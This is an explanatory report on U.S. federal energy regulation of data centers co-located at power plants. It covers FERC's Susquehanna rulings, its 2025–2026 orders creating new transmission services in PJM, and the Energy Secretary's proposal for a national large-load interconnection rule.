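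Constellation answered that the generator, not the data center, uses these services, and that FERC has chosen not to charge generators for them. This is a good answer for the outside power that the reactors need with or without a data center, but a weak one for swings in demand, which the data center causes. PJM told FERC that the amendment did not settle the question, but at a Maryland hearing in September 2024 it said that co-located load benefits from the transmission system "[u]nder any configuration".

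The data center would therefore have used the grid, though probably less than an ordinary customer of the same size. It would have relied on the services that keep the grid stable and, when the second reactor supplied its power, on capacity meant for the whole region. It would have brought in little energy over the transmission lines. A fair charge is probably between nothing and the full network rate.

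PJM's tariff had no obvious way to charge such an amount. It offered network service, which covers all of a customer's load at a site, and point-to-point service, which reserves a set amount of transmission between particular points. Exelon and AEP argued that every load had to take one or the other. They cited a 2020 case in which, they said, FERC had refused to create a third category for Amtrak.

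### FERC rejects the amendment

On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the amendment 2–1. Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See voted to reject it, and Chairman Willie Phillips dissented. The other two commissioners did not take part.

FERC ruled only on whether the agreement's departures from Order No. 2003's standard connection agreement were necessary. It allows such departures only if "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors" make them necessary, and whoever files the agreement has to prove it. FERC did not decide whether the data center used the grid or what it should pay.

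PJM had trouble proving that Susquehanna needed special terms because it had already written similar ones for everyone. Its members had discussed co-location rules for almost two years without agreeing, and in April 2024 PJM published its own guidance. Several of the Susquehanna terms, including those on backup power, closely followed that guidance, and FERC concluded that PJM had not shown that they met a need unique to Susquehanna. PJM had also said that it included some of them because other companies had misunderstood the rules, which weakened its case.

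The decision did not ban co-location, and PJM could file a new amendment with better evidence. The existing agreement still allowed the data center to take up to 300 megawatts. Christie wrote in a concurrence that the arrangement "may make sense" but that PJM had not proved it. He also worried that approval would set a precedent for similar deals before FERC understood their effects on reliability and customers' costs.

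Phillips dissented, mainly on grounds of reliability and national security. He would have approved the amendment and required PJM to report regularly on how the arrangement was working. His reliability argument was strong because the rejection left the data center operating under an older agreement with fewer safeguards. Even the market monitor accepted that the amendment addressed reliability problems that the existing agreement did not.

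Phillips also argued that AI leadership is essential to national security and depends on data centers having enough power. The majority replied that he had not detailed how the decision would cause harm. An extra 180 megawatts at one site seems unlikely to have made much difference to national security.

The commissioners held a technical conference on co-location the same day. FERC uses these conferences to gather evidence on a general problem without deciding a particular case. The agenda included whether co-located loads need transmission service, who should pay for it, and how co-location affects reliability and the supply of capacity. Phillips wrote that FERC had never intended the conference to delay a decision on Susquehanna. In February 2025, FERC (2025) relied on evidence from the conference, together with a complaint from Constellation, to open a case about PJM's general rules for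 co-location.

### The rehearing and the appeal

Susquehanna, but not PJM, asked FERC to reconsider, which a company must do before it can go to court. On April 10, 2025, the commissioners upheld the rejection by the same 2–1 split. They also clarified that other companies could still file non-standard agreements for co-located data centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025).

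Susquehanna appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where part of the dispute was about the word "other" in FERC's test. Susquehanna argued that a specific reliability concern was enough to justify a non-standard term, even if the concern was not unique. FERC argued in its *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) that the phrase "other unique factors" implies that the reliability concerns and legal issues must be unique too.

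FERC's reading is natural, but it puts the first company to try something new at a disadvantage. If other plants will clearly need the same terms, the terms are not unique, and the first plant cannot have them until they are in the tariff. Susquehanna called this a "Catch-22". FERC replied that Susquehanna could seek a new agreement at any time, and that every connection has some peculiarity, so almost any of them could qualify for an exception under a looser test. FERC's test made it difficult to settle the terms of co-location one plant at a time, so changing PJM's tariff was the more practical route.

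PJM withdrew its guidance document in March 2025, before the rehearing decision. FERC argued that the court should disregard the withdrawal because it had to judge the rejection on the evidence available in November 2024. FERC also asked the court to dismiss the appeal because Talen and Amazon had agreed to abandon the disputed arrangement. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when FERC filed its brief in October 2025.

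### Talen and Amazon change the deal

On June 11, 2025, Talen Energy (2025) announced a new contract to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042. This was four times the amount in the rejected amendment. Deliveries would increase gradually and reach the full amount by 2032. Amazon could use the power at the Susquehanna campus or at other sites in Pennsylvania.

Under this contract, the plant sends its power to the grid and PPL delivers it to the data center, an arrangement known as "front of the meter". PPL said large customers like data centers pay significant transmission charges, which helps lower charges for everyone else. Talen expected to switch in the spring of 2026, after changes to the transmission system, and to keep the existing 300-megawatt arrangement until then. The new arrangement did not need FERC's approval, according to Energy Central's *Talen to sell Amazon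 1.9 GW from Susquehanna nuclear plant*.

Talen Energy valued the contract at roughly $18 billion over 17 years. That would be about $63 per megawatt-hour if Amazon took the full amount of power from the first day, but its purchases increase gradually, so the actual price is higher. The $34 in Exelon and AEP's estimate would raise the price by at most about half. Amazon was apparently willing to pay substantial delivery charges to get a large, long-term supply.

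Other data centers may find it harder to give up co-location. Talen expected the Susquehanna campus to be on the grid within about a year, perhaps because the plant already had large transmission lines. A site that needs a line extension could wait much longer.

The new contract avoided the argument over transmission charges, but it did little to relieve PJM's shortage of generation. Amazon's data centers add the same demand to the region whether the power arrives over a private connection or PPL's lines. Talen and Amazon said they would explore building small reactors and try to increase Susquehanna's output, but they did not say how much power either would add, or when.

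## FERC's case against PJM's rules for data centers at power plants

Constellation filed a complaint against PJM on November 22, 2024, three weeks after FERC rejected the larger arrangement at Susquehanna. The company wanted to supply data centers beside its own nuclear plants and argued that PJM's tariff had no rules for a plant owner to follow, according to *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an account of the case by the law firm BCLP.

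In the Susquehanna case, FERC had ruled only on whether one plant needed special terms. Constellation's complaint raised the wider question of whether PJM's general rules were lawful. On February 20, 2025, FERC opened its own show cause proceeding on that question and merged the complaint into it.

In FERC's preliminary view, the rules looked unlawful. According to FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), the tariff did not specify which transmission service, if any, a co-located data center had to take. It also lacked specific rules for studying these arrangements and for charging the data centers for services that keep the grid stable. FERC also worried that co-located data centers could arrive faster than the region could add power plants, though it accepted that a data center connected in the ordinary way might strain supplies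 just as much.

### The replies from PJM, utilities and plant owners

PJM answered on March 24, 2025, that its tariff was lawful, though it might need "improvements and clarifications". It described eight possible arrangements for data centers at power plants, three of which the tariff already allowed, and supported five of the eight. In all five, the data center would count as network load, so the grid would have to be ready to supply all of its demand, at least eventually.

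PJM opposed the two arrangements that most resembled Susquehanna, in which protective equipment cuts the data center off from the grid when the plant fails. It had seen such equipment fail, leaving the data center drawing grid power. PJM thought that a few such sites might be tolerable but that the risk would grow with their number. A witness for Constellation, who had directed transmission planning at PJM, replied that the equipment has a complete backup. The data center could draw grid power only if the generator and both sets of relays failed, and he could not recall PJM planning for that many failures at once. Both may be right, because a failure that is rare at any one site could still worry an operator that expects dozens of sites, each of which could add hundreds of megawatts of demand in an instant.

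Most of the utilities that own transmission lines wanted no new services. They argued that co-located data centers could already take network service or point-to-point service, and cited Talen and Amazon's switch to an ordinary grid connection as evidence that the existing services worked. They estimated that a 480-megawatt data center in ComEd's territory would avoid about $121 million a year in charges if it stayed outside network service, adding $25.57 to a typical household's annual bill. Like the earlier estimate for Susquehanna, this measures lost payments, not necessarily new costs.

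Constellation said that connecting a 1,000-megawatt load would cost about $126 million, which all transmission customers would share if network service were the only choice. That is about a tenth of the cost per megawatt implied by Buckeye's figures for the Dominion zone, so the cost must either vary widely by location or depend heavily on what is counted.

The utilities were not unanimous. AES Ohio was open to other kinds of service, and PSE&G, a New Jersey utility, thought data centers should pay only for their net use of the grid.

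Consumer advocates mostly sided with the utilities. A coalition of them wanted co-located data centers to count as network load and warned that specially tailored services would lead to more litigation. They also feared that moving existing plants into co-location deals would hasten a shortage. NOVEC, an electric cooperative in northern Virginia, argued that ordinary customers had paid for the nuclear plants through regulated rates and borne the risks of building them, so it would be unfair for a single private buyer to get the remaining benefit. Constellation answered that those customers had paid for electricity service and had never bought the plants.

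Two plant owners, Constellation and Talen, conceded that they could accept charges for some of the services that keep the grid stable. Constellation also proposed three options: firm service, a cheaper service for data centers that rely on their own generator, and an interruptible service that would end once the utility had finished its upgrades. The services FERC eventually created resemble these options, though FERC did not adopt Constellation's pricing.

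Several commenters told FERC that data centers might have to wait seven to ten years for power. In November 2025, Constellation asked FERC to decide the case quickly, citing the Energy Secretary's request a month earlier for a national rule. PJM and the utilities objected that a quick decision would prejudge that request. FERC decided the case on December 18.

### What FERC found unlawful

The commissioners voted 5–0, according to *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*, a summary by another law firm, Akerman. FERC had split 2–1 over Susquehanna, but Lindsay See was the only one of those three voters still on the commission.

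The first problem was that PJM's tariff lacked clear terms. Plant owners could not tell from it what they had to do to serve a data center, and FERC found that utilities were treating similar requests differently. No one had to take transmission service on the data center's behalf, so PJM also had no mechanism for dealing with a data center that drew power from the grid. PJM had weakened its defense by conceding that its tariff "did not contemplate" these arrangements.

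FERC put the obligation on the power plant's owner. An owner that wants to serve a co-located data center must name an eligible customer, such as a utility or power marketer, to take transmission service for the data center and pay the charges. An owner that refuses can disconnect its plant from the grid and still supply the data center, but a nuclear plant cannot do this.

This approach let FERC avoid deciding whether it regulates a data center's own connection, a difficult legal question that was central to the Secretary's request. FERC clearly regulates power plants' connections to the interstate grid and the transmission service that data centers use. States still decide who may sell power to a data center and how the eligible customer's costs reach the data center's bill. NOVEC said that Virginia law would not permit the kind of deal Constellation wanted unless the seller was an authorized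 retail supplier for the area. If NOVEC is right, FERC's new rules may matter less in Virginia, which has PJM's best-known cluster of data centers, than in Pennsylvania or Ohio.

The second problem was that PJM had no suitable service for a data center willing to limit its use of the grid. Under network service, utilities must build enough transmission to supply the whole data center, even if it has its own generator and would agree to shut down when that generator failed. FERC found that this could lead to expensive lines that nobody needed. Constellation cited a Duke University study that estimated PJM could add nearly 18 gigawatts of load without new capacity if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.5%, equivalent to about 44 hours at full power. Achieving this would depend on data center owners agreeing to those cuts.

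FERC also protected existing customers from losing a plant that already serves them. Before the plant can divert power to a data center, PJM must study the effect on the grid, and the plant's owner must pay for any upgrades and wait until they are in service. This is fair to other customers, but it takes away some of the speed advantage that attracted data center developers to existing plants.

### Factories with their own generators

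The third problem concerned customers who generate some of their own power. Under rules dating from 2004, a factory that used 80 megawatts and generated 80 on site could have a net demand of zero at the peak, and its supplier would pay no network transmission charge for it. The generator in this arrangement sits behind the customer's meter and was typically added later, whereas co-location typically puts a new data center behind an existing power plant's meter.

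Constellation argued that letting factories but not data centers subtract their own generation was discriminatory. PJM replied that it had designed the rules for much smaller sites, such as "a warehouse with solar panels". If the generator failed, PJM would have to supply the customer with power it had never planned for, using reserves other customers had paid for.

FERC resolved the inconsistency by tightening the old rules, telling PJM to propose a limit on how much demand a customer could subtract at one location. Customers already using the rules could continue for three years, or until the end of an existing contract made for that purpose. In June 2026 FERC accepted PJM's proposed limit of 50 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). PJM had wanted to apply the limit to the size of the generators, but FERC applied it to the demand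 subtracted. The factory in the example can therefore still subtract 50 megawatts and pays for the other 30.

FERC also exempted some plants that produce both heat and electricity. A factory that needs steam from its own power plant has to stop work when the plant stops, so it would not suddenly need 80 megawatts from the grid.

### Four ways to use the grid

The December order lets a co-located data center choose among four transmission services, three of them new. FERC left many of the details to a "paper hearing", in which the parties argue in written briefs, and settled several of them in June 2026.

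With all four, the data center's eligible customer pays for regulation and black start service based on the data center's full demand, even if the data center normally takes nothing from the grid. Regulation keeps supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, and black start restarts the grid after a blackout. This settles part of the Susquehanna dispute. FERC found that the grid has to absorb swings in a co-located data center's demand, and that the data center relies on the grid being restored after a blackout.

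Ordinary network service lets the data center draw all the power it needs at any time. PJM cuts it off only in emergencies, along with other firm customers. The customer pays for both network service and capacity based on the data center's entire demand at the peak, without subtracting what the neighboring plant supplies. The network charge uses the zone's rate. In return, PJM and the utilities include the whole data center in their plans for new lines and generating capacity. However, the data center may have to wait years for upgrades.

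Interim non-firm service is for a data center that has requested network service and is waiting for those upgrades. Until they are finished, the data center can draw only as much power as PJM decides the grid can safely supply, which may be none. Stanisz (2026), a PJM lawyer, stresses in the presentation *Overview of June 18 Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders* that the service is "not a right". When transmission or generating capacity is short, PJM can interrupt the service before it cuts firm customers or calls on customers it pays to reduce their use. The data center may be able to keep taking power from the plant next door during an interruption. The customer pays the full network rate but no capacity charge, because PJM buys no capacity for it. When the upgrades are finished, the service converts automatically to network service.

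Firm contract demand is a permanent alternative for a data center that needs only limited power from the grid. The customer chooses a number of megawatts, and the data center may draw up to that amount, with the same priority as other firm users, but may not exceed it. Transmission, capacity and most other charges apply only to the contracted amount, whether or not the data center uses it. In June, FERC told the utilities to base the price on each zone's network rate.

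This fixed payment addresses a concern that led FERC in the 1990s to refuse to let customers put only part of a site on network service. Utilities measure demand for billing at the peak, so those customers could run their own generators then and draw power from the grid the rest of the year. A customer that pays for 100 megawatts all year can't lower that charge by using less at the peak.

Customers also cannot switch to the cheaper non-firm version whenever capacity prices rise. According to National Law Review, FERC approved a five-year ban on switching and a requirement to give 42 months' notice before ending the service. PJM is supposed to buy capacity three years ahead, so if a customer left sooner, others could end up paying for capacity bought for it.

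Non-firm contract demand suits a data center that expects to run almost entirely on its own plant. The customer can reserve grid power for anything from an hour to a month, for example while the plant is down for maintenance, if the lines have room. In an emergency, PJM can cut this service before it cuts service to firm customers. The customer pays for the transmission it reserves but not for capacity. The utilities wanted to be able to charge as much for this service as for firm service, but FERC required either a lower maximum price or discounts available to everyone.

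A customer can also reserve zero megawatts of non-firm service and pay little beyond the charges for regulation and black start. FERC had considered adding a minimum charge, reasoning that those services could not reach the data center without transmission lines. In June it found too little evidence to set one, but it did not rule out a later proposal or complaint. Commissioner Judy Chang, who had raised the issue in December, called this a reasonable way forward in a statement FERC issued with the order. Consumer advocates could fairly object that a data center reserving zero megawatts pays nothing toward the lines.

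### An illustrative 500-megawatt data center

Suppose a data center with a constant demand of 500 megawatts sits beside a 400-megawatt generator. It could take network service for all 500 megawatts, or contract for 100 megawatts of firm service and get the rest from the generator.

The figures below are illustrative. They use the network rate from the earlier transmission zone example, $100,000 per megawatt a year, and the December 2025 capacity price of $333.44 per megawatt-day. They leave out reserves, the price of the electricity and smaller charges, and assume that the firm contract rate equals the network rate, although the utilities had not yet filed the exact rate.

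| | Full network service | 100 MW of firm contract demand |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum draw from the grid | 500 MW | 100 MW |
| Transmission charge | $50 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Capacity charge | $61 million a year | $12 million a year |
| Regulation and black start | Charged on 500 MW | Charged on 500 MW |
| Demand that PJM plans for | 500 MW | 100 MW |
| If the generator fails | Can keep running on grid power | Must cut its grid use to 100 MW |

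The contract appears to save the data center about $89 million a year, but part of that saving comes at the generator's expense. The generator can sell its capacity to PJM under network service, but under the contract it has to give up its capacity rights for the portion that serves the data center, here all 400 megawatts. At the December price, that capacity would be worth up to $49 million a year. The two companies together therefore save closer to $40 million a year, nearly all of it in transmission charges.

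Whether the generator is new or already exists affects the region's power supply more than the choice of service does. With an existing plant, PJM loses 400 megawatts of supply and gains 100 megawatts of demand under the contract, which widens the gap between supply and demand by 500 megawatts. Network service widens it by the same amount, because PJM keeps the plant but has to supply the whole data center. With a new generator, the gap grows by only about 100 megawatts under either service.

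The two services differ most when the generator fails. A data center on network service can keep running, because PJM has planned for its full demand. A data center with the contract has to cut its demand by 400 megawatts almost at once or switch to its own backup generators. If the failure lasts, it can try to reserve 400 megawatts of non-firm service, but PJM can refuse if the lines are full and can interrupt the service in an emergency. These limits may be acceptable for training an AI model, which can often pause and resume, but are much less attractive for an application that customers expect to work at all hours.

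Even if the generator's output falls only slightly, from 400 to 396 megawatts, the data center has to cut its use by 4 megawatts or exceed its contract. Under the June order's penalty framework, exceeding the limit during a single five-minute interval triggers a penalty for that hour, according to National Law Review. A cautious owner might contract for 110 megawatts instead of 100. At the prices assumed here, the extra 10 megawatts would cost about $2.2 million a year.

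The basic penalty is twice the firm contract rate, or about $23 per megawatt-hour when spread evenly over the hours of the year, so drawing an extra 400 megawatts for one hour would cost only around $9,000. Repeated violations cost more, but the first penalty would hardly deter a company whose data center is worth billions. FERC seems to have recognized this, since it wrote that penalties alone might not be enough. It also required equipment that limits the data center's draw and a full backup for any automatic protection scheme.

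The June order confirms that the data center could sign this contract without buying anything more. PJM had proposed requiring customers to take enough transmission service to cover a data center's entire demand, so this one would have had to add 400 megawatts of non-firm service to its 100 megawatts of firm service. It could have used the non-firm service only when the generator was out. FERC rejected these limits as too inflexible and let customers choose any amount of non-firm service, including none.

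### The June 2026 order and what remains

The June order dealt with challenges to the December decision and the details of the new services. Exelon and FirstEnergy, which own many of PJM's utilities, had asked FERC to reconsider, while Constellation, industrial customers, environmental groups and several developers asked for clarification or changes. FERC did not act within the 30 days the law allows, so its *Notice of Denial of Rehearing by Operation of Law* (2026) treated the requests as denied in February but kept them under consideration.

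FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, upheld most of the earlier decision but made two changes for customers with their own generators. It added the exemption for plants that supply both heat and electricity, and it opened the three new services to any customer that has a generator behind its meter and is willing and able to limit its use of the grid. A large factory that can no longer subtract all of its own generation can therefore choose a firm contract for the remainder.

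FERC accepted PJM's requirement that plant owners name an eligible customer, and most of PJM's explanation of how it would study existing plants whose owners want to serve data centers. It rejected a requirement that those owners sign new connection agreements, since they could amend their existing ones. It also rejected an increase in the study deposit from $25,000 to $50,000, which PJM had not explained.

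PJM wanted to remove customers from the new services after one failure to obey an order to cut their power use, or one malfunction of their protective equipment. FERC allowed removal only after a second incident, though Stanisz notes that PJM can suspend service for up to 120 days after the first malfunction. A data center that loses its contract can still apply for network service, but it may have to wait for upgrades.

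The new services may not be available until June 1, 2029. PJM proposed that date because it would have to change its software and fit the firm contracts into its capacity auctions. FERC acknowledged that the software changes could be significant but told PJM to reconsider the date, calling the issues "urgent in nature". FERC also decided that PJM should study requests for firm contracts in the same batches as requests for network service. Customers with firm contracts may need fewer upgrades, but they still have to wait for the study.

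Rules for new power plants that serve data centers were on a separate schedule. PJM had to clarify, for example, that a new plant could request a connection smaller than its full output if a data center would use the rest. FERC accepted PJM's explanation of those procedures in April 2026 but rejected its revised definition of "co-located load" and ordered another filing by May 18, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026).

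After the June order, PJM and its utilities had until August 17 to file more changes. PJM still had to write detailed study procedures, explain which non-firm customers it would cut first, and set out the metering and control requirements. The utilities had to propose the rates and penalties.

PJM asked for more time for part of this work. On July 30, Stanisz said PJM would make a partial filing by the August deadline and, if FERC agreed, submit the rest around early or mid-November. PJM planned to make that second filing at about the same time as its response to the separate June order on large loads not located at power plants. The December decision, as FERC amended it in June, can be challenged in court.

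## The Energy Secretary's request for a national rule

On October 23, 2025, while FERC was still considering PJM's rules for co-located data centers, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it for a national rule on connecting large loads to the transmission system. He sent a short letter and a 14-page advance notice of proposed rulemaking, or ANOPR. Agencies normally use an ANOPR to gather comments before they draft a rule. Wright's contained 14 principles for a rule and four arguments that FERC had the authority to issue one, but no text that FERC could adopt as it stood (Department of Energy, 2025). He asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

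### What section 403 allows

FERC is part of the Department of Energy, but the Secretary cannot give it orders. Nobody elsewhere in the department supervises its five commissioners, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three of them may belong to one party (Kinsey, *How DOE's Changing Relationship with FERC Implicates the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026).

Wright relied on section 403 of the 1977 Department of Energy Organization Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Initiation of rulemaking procedures before Commission* (2006), the Secretary may propose rules "of general applicability" on matters within FERC's authority and set "reasonable time limits" for a response. FERC must "consider and take final action" on the proposal but has "exclusive jurisdiction" over it, so it can adopt, change or reject it. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking*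 calls such a proposal only the start of the process. The notice "directs" FERC to begin a rulemaking, which overstates the Secretary's power. In the letter, Wright expressed only a "hope" that a final rule would follow.

Energy Secretaries had rarely used section 403. They invoked it in 1979 during an oil shortage and in 1985 to overhaul natural gas regulation, then not again until 2017, according to Kinsey and Akin Gump's *DOE Secretary Uses Rarely Invoked Statutory Authority*. Wright used it three times in 2025, according to a Department of Energy list.

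Kinsey argues that Congress meant section 403 for energy crises, and that frequent use threatens FERC's independence. She also argues that frequent use conflicts with the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide issues of great national importance. The legal argument seems weak, because section 403 plainly lets the Secretary make proposals and does not mention emergencies. The practical concern is more persuasive, because even if FERC rejects a proposal, its staff may spend months collecting and reviewing comments instead of working on FERC's own priorities.

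### Rick Perry's request for coal and nuclear plants

In September 2017, Energy Secretary Rick Perry asked FERC to make certain grid operators pay power plants enough to cover their costs and earn a return if the plants kept 90 days of fuel on site. Mainly coal and nuclear plants would have qualified. Perry argued that the retirement of such plants threatened the grid's ability to withstand emergencies.

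Perry gave FERC 60 days from the proposal's official publication. In December, FERC's chairman asked for 30 more days, and Perry agreed the next day. FERC ended the proceeding on January 8, 2018, two days before the new deadline.

FERC ended the rulemaking on Perry's proposal in its *Order Terminating Rulemaking Proceeding, Initiating New Proceeding, and Establishing Additional Procedures* (2018), writing that it had "no choice". Section 206 required proof that the existing tariffs were unlawful and that Perry's replacement was just and reasonable, and FERC found proof of neither. The grid operators had not identified any plant retirements that might endanger the grid, and Perry's plan would have paid eligible plants regardless of need or cost. FERC opened a new case and told each grid operator to submit information about its grid's ability to withstand disruptions.

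The Perry case shows that a Secretary's deadline can force FERC to answer but not to agree, and it shows what evidence Wright's proposal would need. In his notice, Wright argues for reform in a single paragraph, saying that the growth of large loads has made standard procedures necessary. He gives no example of a utility treating a large load unfairly and no figures for how long customers wait.

FERC would have to show a systemic problem for large loads, but not necessarily a problem at every utility. When a federal appeals court upheld Order No. 888, it accepted FERC's finding of "a fundamental systemic problem in the industry", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2002).

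### AI, factories and energy policy

Wright presented the request as part of the administration's plans for AI and manufacturing. He wrote that both would require "unprecedented and extraordinary quantities of electricity" and large investments in transmission. The proposal covered any large load, so it would have benefited new steel mills and chip factories as well as data centers.

The Department of Energy promised much shorter studies and lower upgrade costs in *Secretary Wright Acts to Unleash American Industry and Innovation* (2025), the press release issued with the letter. The notice contains no estimate of either reduction.

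On the same day, Wright asked FERC to clarify that third parties cannot veto preliminary permits for hydroelectric projects. In August he had asked it to withdraw a draft policy on approving natural gas pipelines. Kinsey considers the 2025 requests indirect support for fossil fuels. The large-load proposal may well have that effect if data centers build gas plants to connect sooner. But unlike Perry's 90-day requirement, its principles do not favor any fuel.

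### What the Supreme Court decided in New York v. FERC

The biggest legal question was whether FERC could regulate a retail customer's connection to the grid at all. The Supreme Court has come closest to answering it in *New York v. FERC*, the 2002 case about Order No. 888.

A utility can sell power and delivery together for one price, which is called "bundled" service, or charge for them separately. In Order No. 888, FERC applied its open access rules to retail customers' transmission service when it was sold separately, but not when it was bundled. New York argued that FERC should not have applied the rules to retail transmission sold separately, while Enron, the energy trading company, argued that FERC should have applied them to bundled transmission too.

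The justices unanimously rejected New York's argument. Congress had limited FERC's authority over electricity sales to wholesale ones, but it had not limited FERC's authority over interstate transmission in the same way.

The Supreme Court rejected Enron's argument 6–3, holding that FERC could choose to leave bundled service alone. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, assumed "for present purposes" that FERC had the authority Enron described, without deciding whether it did. He warned that a federal claim over all retail transmission would have "even greater implications" for the states' regulation of retail sales.

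The ruling therefore helps Wright most when a data center, or someone acting for it, buys transmission separately from power. In states without retail competition, large customers typically buy the two bundled from the local utility, and the Court left FERC's authority over bundled service unsettled. The case also did not concern the process of connecting a customer to the grid.

Wright's notice also relies on a partial dissent in *New York v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* by Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Anthony Kennedy. Thomas argued that Congress had given FERC authority over all interstate transmission "without qualification". He pointed out that electricity spreads over every available path in the grid, so nobody can separate the flows that serve bundled customers from the rest. He also objected that FERC's approach could let a state's decision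 about its own retail market determine how far federal authority reached.

The last objection is a good one, because two identical data centers could connect to the same interstate grid under different regulators if only one state lets large customers choose their supplier. But a dissent is not binding, and Thomas would have sent the case back for FERC to determine whether utilities were discriminating and what remedy would be appropriate. He did not want the Court to make FERC regulate bundled service. The notice omits this part of his opinion.

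Wright could have found better support in a passage of the majority opinion that his notice does not cite. Stevens wrote that if FERC investigated and found undue discrimination in the retail market, section 206 would require a remedy, which "could very well" include regulating bundled transmission. Wright could have used this passage to argue for a national rule, but he would have needed evidence of discrimination, which his notice lacked.

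### Four arguments for federal authority

In Order No. 2003, which an appeals court upheld in 2007, FERC called the connection of a power plant a "critical component of open access transmission service". Wright argued that the same is true of connecting a large load. As a practical matter he was right, since a customer cannot use a transmission line without connecting to it.

The comparison with power plants is imperfect, however. A power plant typically connects to sell power at wholesale, which FERC regulates, while a data center connects to buy it at retail. Utilities also have less reason to obstruct a future customer than a competing plant. The argument is stronger for a data center that brings its own generator or buys from a competing supplier, because the utility could then lose a sale.

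FERC can regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates. Wright cited *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, the 2016 case in which the Supreme Court upheld FERC's rules for paying customers to reduce their electricity use. A data center that arrives before the region has enough generation can raise wholesale prices, as PJM's customers have experienced.

The difficulty is showing that a connection procedure affects wholesale prices "directly". In the 2016 case, FERC was regulating payments made in the wholesale market, whereas a connection procedure affects prices by changing when and where new demand appears. A county's decision to approve a factory does that too, yet FERC has no authority over zoning. The argument would need a limit on which effects count as direct, and Wright did not suggest one.

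Wright's third argument was that the proposal left state powers alone, because FERC would not regulate retail sales to large loads or decide where companies could build or expand power plants. This argument answers an objection more than it establishes FERC's authority, and whether it holds depends on how FERC writes the details.

A case FERC decided on October 27, four days after the letter, shows how difficult those details can be. Tri-State, a cooperative that supplies power to 40 utilities in four western states, had proposed its own terms for large loads. Its members had asked to add ten large loads, several of which could be as large as 1,000 megawatts, to a system with a peak of only 2,500 megawatts. FERC rejected the terms 3–0 because Tri-State had not shown that they did not extend to retail service, Utility Dive reported. FERC did not decide whether it could regulate the connection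 of loads to the transmission system.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had opposed Tri-State's plan partly on jurisdictional grounds, and had also complained that different rules at every utility were holding back development. A national rule would address the problem of differing rules, but it would have to withstand the jurisdictional objection. Tri-State (2026) announced that FERC had approved its large-load tariff in August 2026, subject to a further filing. A wholesale supplier can therefore set some terms for large loads without taking over the states' role.

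Finally, Wright argued that denying FERC this authority would defeat the purpose of the Federal Power Act. Large loads connect to transmission lines in order to use interstate transmission service, which only FERC can regulate. *New York v. FERC* offers some support, because the Court held that the Act's general language about preserving state regulation cannot override a specific grant of federal authority.

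But the specific grant of authority is over "transmission", and the dispute is about whether connecting a customer counts as transmission. Congress also wanted the states to keep control of retail sales, so arguments based on Congress's purpose can support either side.

Wright's case is strong for customers who buy transmission service separately from power and uncertain for those who buy the two as a bundle. A rule that covered both would be open to challenge in the states where FERC's authority is least clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025) describes the change as a major expansion.

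### Which customers the rule would cover

Wright proposed that the rule cover new loads larger than 20 megawatts that connect directly to transmission lines. It would also cover a "hybrid facility", his term for a load and a power plant that share a connection, if the load itself exceeded 20 megawatts.

The rule covered only transmission lines so that it would avoid local distribution systems, which Congress left to the states. FERC would tell the two apart with an existing seven-factor test of what a line is mainly used for. A 25-megawatt data center would therefore come under the federal procedure if it connected to a transmission line, but would stay under state rules if it connected to a distribution line.

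The 20-megawatt threshold came from Order No. 2003's definition of a large power plant, not from any analysis of large loads. Wright asked for comments on other thresholds and on whether FERC needed one. A low threshold would increase the workload by bringing in many ordinary factories along with the biggest data centers.

Unlike orders addressed only to the six grid operators, a national rule would also have applied to utilities in regions without a grid operator, including much of the Southeast.

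### Changes to the studies

Wright wanted grid operators and utilities to study loads and power plants together where practicable. Suppose a new 300-megawatt data center and a new 300-megawatt plant are to be connected near each other. If engineers study them separately, they may conclude that the plant needs a stronger line to carry its power away and that the data center needs another line to bring power in. If they study both together, they can see that much of the power will travel only a short distance.

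Developers of large loads would also have to pay standard study deposits, show that their projects were ready and pay penalties for withdrawing, as power plant developers do. A developer who applied to three utilities for one data center would put down three deposits and risk penalties for withdrawing two of the requests. These costs should reduce duplicate requests and make forecasts more reliable, though a large technology company could afford them more easily than a small developer.

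Loads would get a faster study if they agreed to let the grid operator cut their power. Co-located sites would too, if they also let the operator control their generators. The operator's control would have to be reliable enough to use in both daily operations and grid planning.

Wright asked whether these studies could take as little as 60 days. Compared with American Transmission Company's timetable for planning and studies, that could save four months to well over a year. Not having to wait for construction might save even more time. If a data center can stop using grid power on the few afternoons when a line would overload, the utility may not need to replace the line before connecting the data center.

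He also asked whether utilities should study these requests one at a time instead of in batches. That could be faster for the first applicant, but it risks the repeated restudies PJM faced with power plants before 2023.

### Who would pay for upgrades

Under the proposal, large loads would pay the full cost of the network upgrades that the studies assigned to them. In PJM, by contrast, all transmission customers in a zone usually share the cost of upgrades for a utility's new data center.

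Wright left open whether the customer would ultimately bear the full 100%, because he also asked whether it should get some of the money back through credits, and over how many years. Suppose a data center pays $200 million for upgrades. Without credits, it bears the whole cost. With full credits spread over ten years, it would get back $20 million a year, ignoring interest, and the cost would gradually move to everyone who uses the grid. The data center would still bear the risk of its own failure, since it would have recovered only $60 million if it closed after three years.

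Credits are justifiable because other customers may benefit from a stronger grid and the data center's utility also pays regular transmission charges. But credits would weaken the protection that the 100% rule appears to offer other customers.

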